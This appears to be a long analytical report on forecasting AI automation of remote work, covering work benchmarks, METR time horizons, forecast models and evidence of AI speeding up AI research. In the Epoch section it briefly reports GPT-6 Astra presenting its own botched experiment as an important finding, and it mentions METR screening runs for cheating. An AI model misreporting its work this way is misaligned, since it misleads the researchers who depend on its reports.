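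Clients would face the same difficulty. At a success rate of 41.3 per cent and the median price of $200, the cost condition from the first section limits the combined cost of an attempt and its check to about $83, which is less than the $150 budget that Fable 5 had for each project. At the average price of $633, the limit is about $261, leaving more room for a careful check. These limits assume that AI succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects. The index's own measure of savings, autoflation, leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of finding out which ones failed, so it will overstate a real client's savings.

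### An illustration: where the curve would lead

According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety said when announcing November's result that the score doubles every three months. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in a little over twelve months fits that claim, since it amounts to about four doublings. The score can't double twice more, however, because it is a share of projects and would reach 165 per cent.

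A logistic curve avoids this problem. It is shaped like a stretched S, rising slowly at first, fastest at 50 per cent, and then more slowly as it approaches 100. The odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of successes, grow by the same factor every month.

Suppose the only known scores were 2.5 per cent at the end of October 2025 and 15.8 per cent eight months later. The odds rose from 0.025 / 0.975, or 0.026, to 0.158 / 0.842, or 0.188, which is a 7.3-fold increase, or about 28 per cent a month. At that rate, the score would reach 50 per cent (odds of 1) 6.7 months after the second score, in late January 2027, and 90 per cent (odds of 9) after 15.6 months, in October 2027.

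These dates are too weakly supported to use as a forecast. Two points determine a logistic curve, so the data can't show whether progress follows one. The first point rests on only six successful projects. The two scores also come from different setups, so part of the slope reflects a one-off improvement in working conditions. Extending the curve assumes that this improvement will recur every eight months. For example, if the 2025 agents would have scored 5 per cent with the July setup, the same calculation gives 50 per cent in May 2027 and 90 per cent only in July 2028.

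The scores since July show how fragile the forecast is. On 10 November the curve was at about 35 per cent. Until Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, the best score on the index was 21.3 per cent, well below the curve. Fable 5.2 scored above it. A new curve through the first and latest scores reaches 50 per cent in late December 2026 and 90 per cent in late August 2027, but the next model could easily move those dates again.

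The scores also may not approach 100 per cent. A second freelancer given the same briefs would probably not match the first on every project, and AI as good as a typical professional might level off at a similar score. Even a perfect score would apply only to the kinds of project in the index. The Center for AI Safety has suggested that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people, a claim that goes well beyond what its test measures.

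### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

In early 2026, results on GDPval, OpenAI's test of paid work, made AI look much closer to replacing office workers. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Experts in each occupation wrote the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a customer's quote from a price list. In another, the head of a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. Experts compare the AI's work with a human professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

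APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, falls between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, which include valuing a company's payments to shareholders under a different tax structure. The agent has no web access and has to find what it needs in a file system full of duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. Most tasks end in a written answer, which another AI checks against a list of facts. Brand and Burnham think this grading method is reasonable because the facts are fairly objective, unlike the quality of a ring or a video.

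They compared the three tests in February 2026, several model generations ago:

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Existing freelance projects | Written by professionals, then made harder | Written by professionals |
| Usual result | Images, 3D models, video, audio | Short written answer | Documents and spreadsheets |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
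| Who judges | People | AI | People |
| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The gap is just as wide for a single model. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71 per cent of GDPval's tasks but completed 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. It ran at a lower effort setting on the Remote Labor Index, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

AI probably does better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index mainly because the two test different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do best, while most projects in the Remote Labor Index require visual or audio work. Scale Labs found that the few projects the first agents completed included report writing and data retrieval, which are close to what GDPval tests. Project length doesn't seem to explain the gap. The index's projects are longer, but its success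 rates don't fall as the human working time rises.

GDPval's tasks are also easier than real work. The experts who wrote them supplied the relevant files and little else, so the AI doesn't have to work out which documents matter. More than half the tasks involve web research, and about 5 per cent require a judgement as of a date that has since passed. For example, an AI asked to analyse the energy market for the first half of 2025 can now look up what happened.

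The judges may also be answering different questions. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index decide whether a client would accept the work, while GDPval's experts choose the version they prefer. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about whether those experts think like a paying customer or go by appearance. For example, a neatly formatted price quote with the wrong price might do well in a quick comparison but lose the firm money.

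GDPval is still the more relevant of the two tests for workers who spend their day on short reports and spreadsheets, and its 74 per cent result was striking even in February. The Remote Labor Index is a better guide to whether AI can deliver a finished product that no one needs to correct.

### Tasks without a workplace

Brand and Burnham object that every task in all three tests is self-contained. The AI receives a single set of instructions, works alone and hands in a result. An employee usually learns what a manager wants through questions, drafts and corrections, and has to fit the work to the company's policies and its other projects. The objection applies less to freelancers, who often work from a short brief with little knowledge of the client's business. But the index left out freelance projects that needed a conversation with the client.

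A drop-in remote worker would need to notice when something is missing and ask about it. HiL-Bench, one of several newer tests of this skill, comes from Scale Labs and requires an agent to recognise gaps in the information it receives and ask useful questions about them. The leading model scores about 80 and GPT-6 Astra about 65. Because HiL-Bench tests this skill separately, it can't show whether an agent would ask the right question halfway through a 30-hour project.

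Brand and Burnham therefore expect that AI with near-perfect scores on these tests would change jobs more than eliminate them. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning it, handing it to AI and checking the results, much as programmers already do. This seems right for salaried office work. It seems less likely to hold for a freelancer who sells logos or sound effects one at a time, because the job is nearly the same as the test project.

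### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI has tried to test AI under more realistic workplace conditions by using tasks from its own work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tested AI on three of his tasks. In October, the organisation extended the idea in the Epoch Automation Reports, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the design of experiments. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

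Epoch's staff marked the results against a rubric listing what they would expect from a colleague's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the items on average. They still count every task as failed, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it.

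Missing one item on a checklist can make the rest of the work unusable. For example, the accountant from the first section could produce a month-end report with the right layout, dates and bank balance, which would satisfy most of a checklist. But if the report misstates the revenue, the firm can't use it until somebody finds and corrects the error.

Hong and colleagues suspect that the models pick up the easy items and miss the hard ones, so a score of 65 per cent does not mean that AI is about two-thirds of the way to doing the job. The models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In a graphics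 task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still put so much into a chart that readers would have struggled to understand it.

An AI can meet most of a task's requirements and still rarely complete the whole task. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the AI has the same, independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 65 per cent, it meets all ten about once in 75 attempts. At 95 per cent, it does so about six times in ten. Usable work could therefore arrive quite suddenly, after a long period in which AI seemed mostly competent but still needed constant correction.

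Real mistakes tend to cluster in the harder tasks, so the actual gap is smaller, though still large. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test with 122 public tasks from professional work, lists both a score, which presumably gives credit for partial success, and a pass rate. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4 per cent, with a pass rate of 45.9 per cent.

In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that six newer models also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. They included Fable 5.2, which had just doubled the record on the Remote Labor Index. Mollick (2026), a business school professor who writes about AI, used Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. But he finds that many tasks still contain some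 part at which it does much worse than people, and that these weak spots are harder to describe than the obvious errors of older models.

The Epoch reports cover eleven tasks at one research organisation, which can't represent remote work in general, and research may be harder to automate than most office jobs. The models also had a single attempt, whereas a new employee would get comments on a first draft. The test deliberately leaves out some tasks that AI can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

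## Can the length of tasks AI completes be used to predict a date?

Epoch's office tasks and the Remote Labor Index show what AI could do in 2025 and 2026, but neither goes back far enough to show a long trend. METR's time horizon covers models released since 2019. It is the length of task an AI can complete with a stated probability, usually 50 or 80 per cent, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. The horizon has kept doubling every few months, so forecasters can extend the trend to estimate when it will reach tasks that take a person a year.

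### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task and times them. Most tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people have about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

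2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had. Reviewers look for runs in which it got its score by cheating.

3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is the S-shape from the last section, but sloping downwards, because the chance of success falls as the human time rises.

4. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it crosses 80.

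On such a curve, the odds of success on a task of *t* hours are (*h* / *t*)ᵇ, where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives the model's 50 per cent horizon as roughly 16 hours, and Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives its 80 per cent horizon as 4 hours. Cutting the length to a quarter therefore raises the odds from 1 (50 per cent) to 4 (80 per cent), so *b* is 1 and the chance of success is 16 / (16 + *t*).

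This gives the model a 94 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on a 64-hour task. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. The ten-minute figure is only inferred from the curve. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. But an employer who wants to stop checking an AI's work would care more about the ten-minute figure than about the 16 hours.

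The horizon measures how hard a task an AI can complete, not how long the AI can work alone. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean the AI has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

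A long task also has to be one that can't be divided among many people working separately. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR has in mind work like repairing a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### How fast the horizon is growing

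| Model | Year | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | Roughly 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The first four figures come from METR (2026), which re-estimated older models in January with a larger set of tasks. The last comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

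*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR's January figures support the speed-up, with a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In April, the AI Futures Project used a doubling time of four months for Kokotajlo's forecast and four and a half for Lifland's, down from five and a half for both. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update.

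These rates depend partly on which tasks METR includes. With the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Changing the tasks lowered the estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, so the estimated growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 became faster.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a horizon of about six minutes, so the trend since 2024 starts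 within the 2-to-30-minute range, and the 89-day doubling time probably overstates the pace of improvement.

But growth stayed fast after models had passed that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. At that rate, the horizon doubles every 3.7 months, which is close to the November figure.

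### From a horizon to a date

The calculation needs a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to the start. Suppose the target is an 80 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. The best 80 per cent horizon in early 2026 was 4 hours, so the horizon has to grow 500-fold, which takes about nine doublings. A target of three working years adds about 1.6 more.

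| Doubling time | One working year | Three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original trend) | Mid-2031 | Spring 2032 |
| 4.5 months (Lifland) | Summer 2029 | Early 2030 |
| 4 months (Kokotajlo) | Early 2029 | Autumn 2029 |
| 3.6 months (November update) | Late 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | Mid-2028 | Autumn 2028 |

METR's rates are for the 50 per cent horizon, but it finds very similar trends at 80 per cent. Changing the doubling time moves the date by up to about three years, while tripling the target moves it by less than a year. An error in the starting value matters even less. If the true figure for early 2026 was 2 hours, each date should be one doubling time later.

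Recent results count against the slowest row. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, started from Opus 4.6 and the seven-month trend, and expected AI to complete tasks lasting a week in 2028, a month in 2029 and a year in 2031. Those dates fit a week of 168 hours. For a working week of 40 hours, the same trend gives early 2027, and GPT-6 Astra got there by November 2026. (The two ways of counting a year, as 2,000 working hours or 8,760 calendar hours, are about two doublings apart, so a forecast of "year-long tasks" needs to specify which it means.)

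The larger problem is that the trend line has to be extended far beyond the evidence. METR warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because the best models were already succeeding at most of them. As of the January revision, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer, and it relied on estimates for the rest. Its range for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from under three hours to over twelve. The November update adds much longer tasks, but GPT-6 Astra has reached only a working week, and a working year is fifty times as long.

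### How the AI Futures Model uses the horizon

The AI Futures Project's model relates the horizon to effective compute rather than simply extrapolating it over time. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method can train an equally good model with half the computation, the same chips provide twice the effective compute.

A forecaster first chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The model then uses the past relationship between horizon and effective compute to estimate how much effective compute such an AI would require, and projects when a leading company will have that much. If chip supplies or research slowed, the projected date would be later. Extending the past trend in horizon over time would not account for this delay, because it assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue at the same rate.

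The required horizon is mostly a matter of judgement. In April, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one, at 80 per cent reliability, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the predicted date forward by about six months. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. An AI might complete year-long tasks that have clear instructions and automatic tests, but still be unable to take over from an engineer who has to find out what the users want.

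In August, Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other ways of setting the requirement. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In a simple version with Kokotajlo's estimates, uplift is 2 now and has to reach 20. The part above 1 doubles every five months. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the predicted date is May 2028.

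All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than three separate groups arriving at the same date would be. The same people chose the inputs for each method, and Kokotajlo had already taken the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt into account in his figure of five months.

### If each doubling comes faster than the last

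So far the doubling time has been constant. Lifland and colleagues report strong disagreement about whether the horizon should grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases. It might if longer projects need few new abilities. A person who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year one, so an AI that has learned to plan, keep notes and recover from its mistakes might go from months to years with little further improvement.

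A small change of this kind has a large effect. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Nine doublings then take about 24 months instead of 36, which moves the one-year target from early 2029 to early 2028. The horizon reaches three working years less than three months later. An unlimited number of doublings would take 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on adds up to 40. The horizon would therefore become infinite in mid-2029, and the dispute over whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one year or three would hardly matter.

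METR tested a curve that rises to infinity in this way on models released between 2019 and March 2025, and found that a plain exponential fitted much better. In its later figures, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting year gets later, which looks more like acceleration. But a single change of pace around 2024 would produce the same pattern. The doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) in the November update is longer than the 89 days METR found in January. METR used different tasks for these two figures, so they don't rule out acceleration, but they give no sign that it has continued.

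METR also rejects an S-curve, which rises and then levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. An S-curve fitted only to data from the early rise could level off at almost any height.

### Does length measure difficulty outside software?

The trend matters for most remote jobs only if it also holds outside software. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If bookkeeping had a horizon 100 times shorter than software and both grew at the same rate, bookkeeping would be 6.6 doublings behind, which is a little over two years if horizons double every four months and almost four years if they double every seven.

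A more basic difficulty is that success rates on the Remote Labor Index don't fall as the human working time rises, so a curve fitted to them would be roughly flat and never cross 50 or 80 per cent at a meaningful length. In design and video work, an AI that can't operate the software properly will fail at both a two-hour job and a sixty-hour one. Once it can, it may succeed at both, but no one could predict from a time horizon when that would happen.

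METR lists other reasons why even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI take over all jobs. The people it times know as little about the task as a new hire or a freelancer would, so an employee familiar with the project could do the same work faster. Its tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

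### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports how often agents complete tasks that the company's researchers give them. Agents working alone succeeded at 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

The kind of work made a larger difference than its length. Some of the rates below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article about the report:

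| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models | 25% |

Success rates also vary across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. Typical tasks in these categories may differ in length, which would explain part of the spread. But the top and bottom of the table are 54 points apart, whereas doubling the length of a task lowered success by only 11 points in October. A single time horizon for "AI research" therefore hides most of that variation.

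Agents achieve more when people step in. In September, the first *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also found that over half the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs help partway through a day's work can save a researcher a lot of time, but it can't yet replace one.

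### Naam's case against the charts

Naam used the OpenAI figures and similar ones from Google to estimate that the 80 per cent horizon in real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The OpenAI figure is already generous, because Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

For comparison, Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Among the models METR has measured, the 80 per cent horizon roughly doubles with every five points on the index, so a new model's score can be used to estimate its horizon. The estimate is about nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times the real-work figure, and about six hours at Google, 41 times the real-work figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

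Part of this gap was predictable, because METR's times are for people new to the task, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Unclear instructions and the lack of automatic tests could plausibly explain the factor of three or four that would remain.

A 33-fold gap between METR's tasks and real work need not delay the Automated Coder if the gap stays the same size. Kokotajlo's requirement of one working year, or 2,000 hours, is measured on METR's scale, and Naam acknowledges that the *AI 2027* team knew real work might be much harder. With a constant gap, 2,000 hours on that scale corresponds to about 60 hours of real work, and going from 16 minutes to 60 hours takes as many doublings as going from nine hours to 2,000. Requiring AI to complete a full year of *real* work alone would add five doublings, or between 20 months and three years.

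Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates points the same way. It treats the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draws METR's kind of curve through them:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
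| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of real work tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50 per cent success rate has kept up fairly well with METR's trend, but the length they can complete with an 80 per cent success rate has grown much more slowly. Agents have become much better at occasionally finishing long tasks, but not much more reliable on short ones. If the length at 80 per cent kept doubling every 19 months, nine doublings would take 14 years instead of three.

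The 80 per cent row is much weaker than the other, because it extends each curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. The nearly exact match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because Naam's figure includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't.

Changes in what researchers ask for could also make progress look slower than it is. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, and its September report says they handed over longer and higher-level work. If a three-hour task in October was usually harder than a three-hour task in March, the same success rate would mean a better model. Progress could also look faster than it is, because an AI system decided whether each task in the September report had succeeded. The automated judge used for the Remote Labor Index overstated success more than twofold.

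It is also unclear how well people would do by this standard. A capable new researcher might be unable to finish one in five assignments without asking for help, especially if some were badly explained. An 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes would then reflect the assignments as much as the AI's ability.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update tries to measure some of what its older tasks left out by including longer tasks and more open-ended ones that bear on automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

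The way companies train models may explain why models lag behind on these tasks. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is easy when a computer can run the code or check the proof, but much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's new tasks, said he wasn't surprised that models did badly on open-ended work.

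Two kinds of task are too few to show how fast judgement is improving, and designing a useful test of AI is hard even for a specialist. But the results fit those from Epoch's office. Two of the models that fell short in Hong's test are at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so their estimated time horizons are among the longest of any AI.

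## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The forecasts with the earliest dates assume that AI will first automate AI research, and that the automated researchers will soon build systems able to do the rest of remote work. They don't depend on AI companies training models for accounting, sales and management one at a time. Progress would speed up through a feedback loop. A company uses its current model for part of its coding and experiments, so it finishes the next model sooner. The next model can do more of the work, so the one after that takes even less time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "full recursive self-improvement" for the point at which AI systems can build their own successors.

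AI's work on its own development will make progress accelerate only if two conditions are met. AI has to raise the pace of progress, which is harder than raising the amount of work that staff complete. The gains also have to outweigh the growing difficulty of research and the limits of computing power.

### From busier staff to faster progress

Output is much easier to measure than progress. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this implies for a researcher's total output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents more than double that output in all of Kwa's models. Others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

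Anthropic's own staff gave a far higher figure in informal polls, where users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Taken literally, this would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as having every employee work 12 times as fast without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets an earlier claim of a fourfold gain in the same way and finds even that very unlikely. One reason for doubt, raised in a METR (2026) survey of AI use, is that people also use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before.

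When AI makes researchers more productive, research speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments still take time to run. Suppose the staff on a ten-week project spend five weeks writing code and analysing results, and five weeks waiting for experiments. If AI makes them 1.7 times as productive, their five weeks of work shrink to 2.9, but the experiments take as long as before. The project now takes 7.9 weeks, so research goes 1.26 times as fast.

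Companies also improve their models by training on more chips and buying more data, so better methods account for only part of progress. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 per cent of progress to better methods. At 70 per cent, if methods improve 1.26 times as fast, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 0.7 × 1.26 + 0.3, or 1.18.

| Staff productivity | Length of project | Speed of research | Speed of overall progress |
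|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 weeks | 1 | 1 |
| 1.7 times | 7.9 weeks | 1.26 | 1.18 |
| 2 times (Kwa's minimum) | 7.5 weeks | 1.33 | 1.23 |
| 12 times (Anthropic's polls) | 5.4 weeks | 1.85 | 1.59 |
| Staff work takes no time | 5 weeks | 2 | 1.7 |

The five-week split is invented, and a company that waits less for experiments would gain more. The example also assumes the staff run the same experiments as before. If AI helped them choose better ones, the other five weeks would shrink too.

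### Harder research and scarce chips

Whether AI development keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the amount of research a company can do in a month, and the first generation takes a year to build. If each generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though AI does more of the work.

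Research in other fields has become much harder. In a study that Guzey discusses, Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because the industry kept adding researchers. An AI company could add researchers by running more copies of its model, but it would need more chips to run them.

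Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses, very roughly, that AI companies use 60 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, 30 per cent to train the next model and 10 per cent for experiments. If running AI researchers took half of the experimental share, the wait for experiments in the ten-week project would double from five weeks to ten. The project would then still take ten weeks, even if the AI did the staff's part instantly. The company could take chips from serving customers instead, but those customers help pay for the research.

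The number of researchers who can usefully work at once is also limited. A speaker on Epoch After Hours, Epoch AI's podcast, suggested that the pace of progress might rise with roughly the square root of research effort, so a hundred times the effort would make progress ten times as fast. The speaker thought even this was too generous for very large increases in effort. Similarly, a factory can't improve an assembly line arbitrarily fast by sending more and more engineers to study it.

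### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look that outsiders have had at this loop. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied data that AI companies almost never share. According to the summary that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, this included:

- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
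- the history of improvements in training methods and in the use of chips and data
- the amount of computing power that went into training
- headcount, code output and spending on AI agents
- internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done by itself.

They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It measured improvement by the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Naam used to estimate time horizons.

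METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published earlier because it includes unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and has otherwise kept to its old pace.

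METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", since the index consists of tests that are easy to mark. METR warns that such tests may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

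### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

METR reached its figure of roughly 80 per cent partly by elimination. It is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks that causes like these mattered a good deal in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The interviews and surveys also fit a doubling caused by AI, although METR considers the polls with the twelvefold figure very weak evidence.

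The 80 per cent refers to the extra progress, which is 0.9 on the index. AI's share of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would bring progress to about 1.7 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues derive the same figure from the study, and stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the ten-week example, faster staff could speed up progress that much only if their work took no time at all. So if METR is right, either experiments slow Anthropic down less than the example assumes, or AI is also helping it get more out of its experiments.

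Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and not yet by working entirely on its own. METR saw some signs that AI's independent work will soon matter more.

The finding also matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI doubles the pace of progress. In August, the company reported that it hadn't reached that point. METR concluded that the public version of that report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's study as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

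### Is it the AI or the money?

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, however, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam, summarising their analysis, notes that it leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee, reports a similar objection from other sceptics, who point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' abilities.

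METR's finding on computing power is only a partial answer to this, because it covers the chips that train the models but not what a company spends on experiments, data, salaries and running AI agents for its staff. Spending on agents makes the two explanations overlap. If Anthropic spends far more on running Claude and research speeds up as a result, an economist could correctly attribute the gain to spending, and METR could correctly attribute it to AI.

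If better models let a company make more progress with the same budget, the feedback loop can sustain itself. But if each doubling of the pace requires several times the money, the loop will last only as long as investors keep funding it. To know which is happening, outsiders would need to know how much progress Anthropic gets per dollar and whether that is rising.

Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which is easier than extending the lead. Catching up can't easily explain the latest gains, because the three unreleased models are better than any released model. Robin Hanson lists further possibilities in Overcoming Bias, such as a one-time jump, a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning, or training that improves test scores more than real ability. METR's own warning about easily marked tests is consistent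 with the last possibility.

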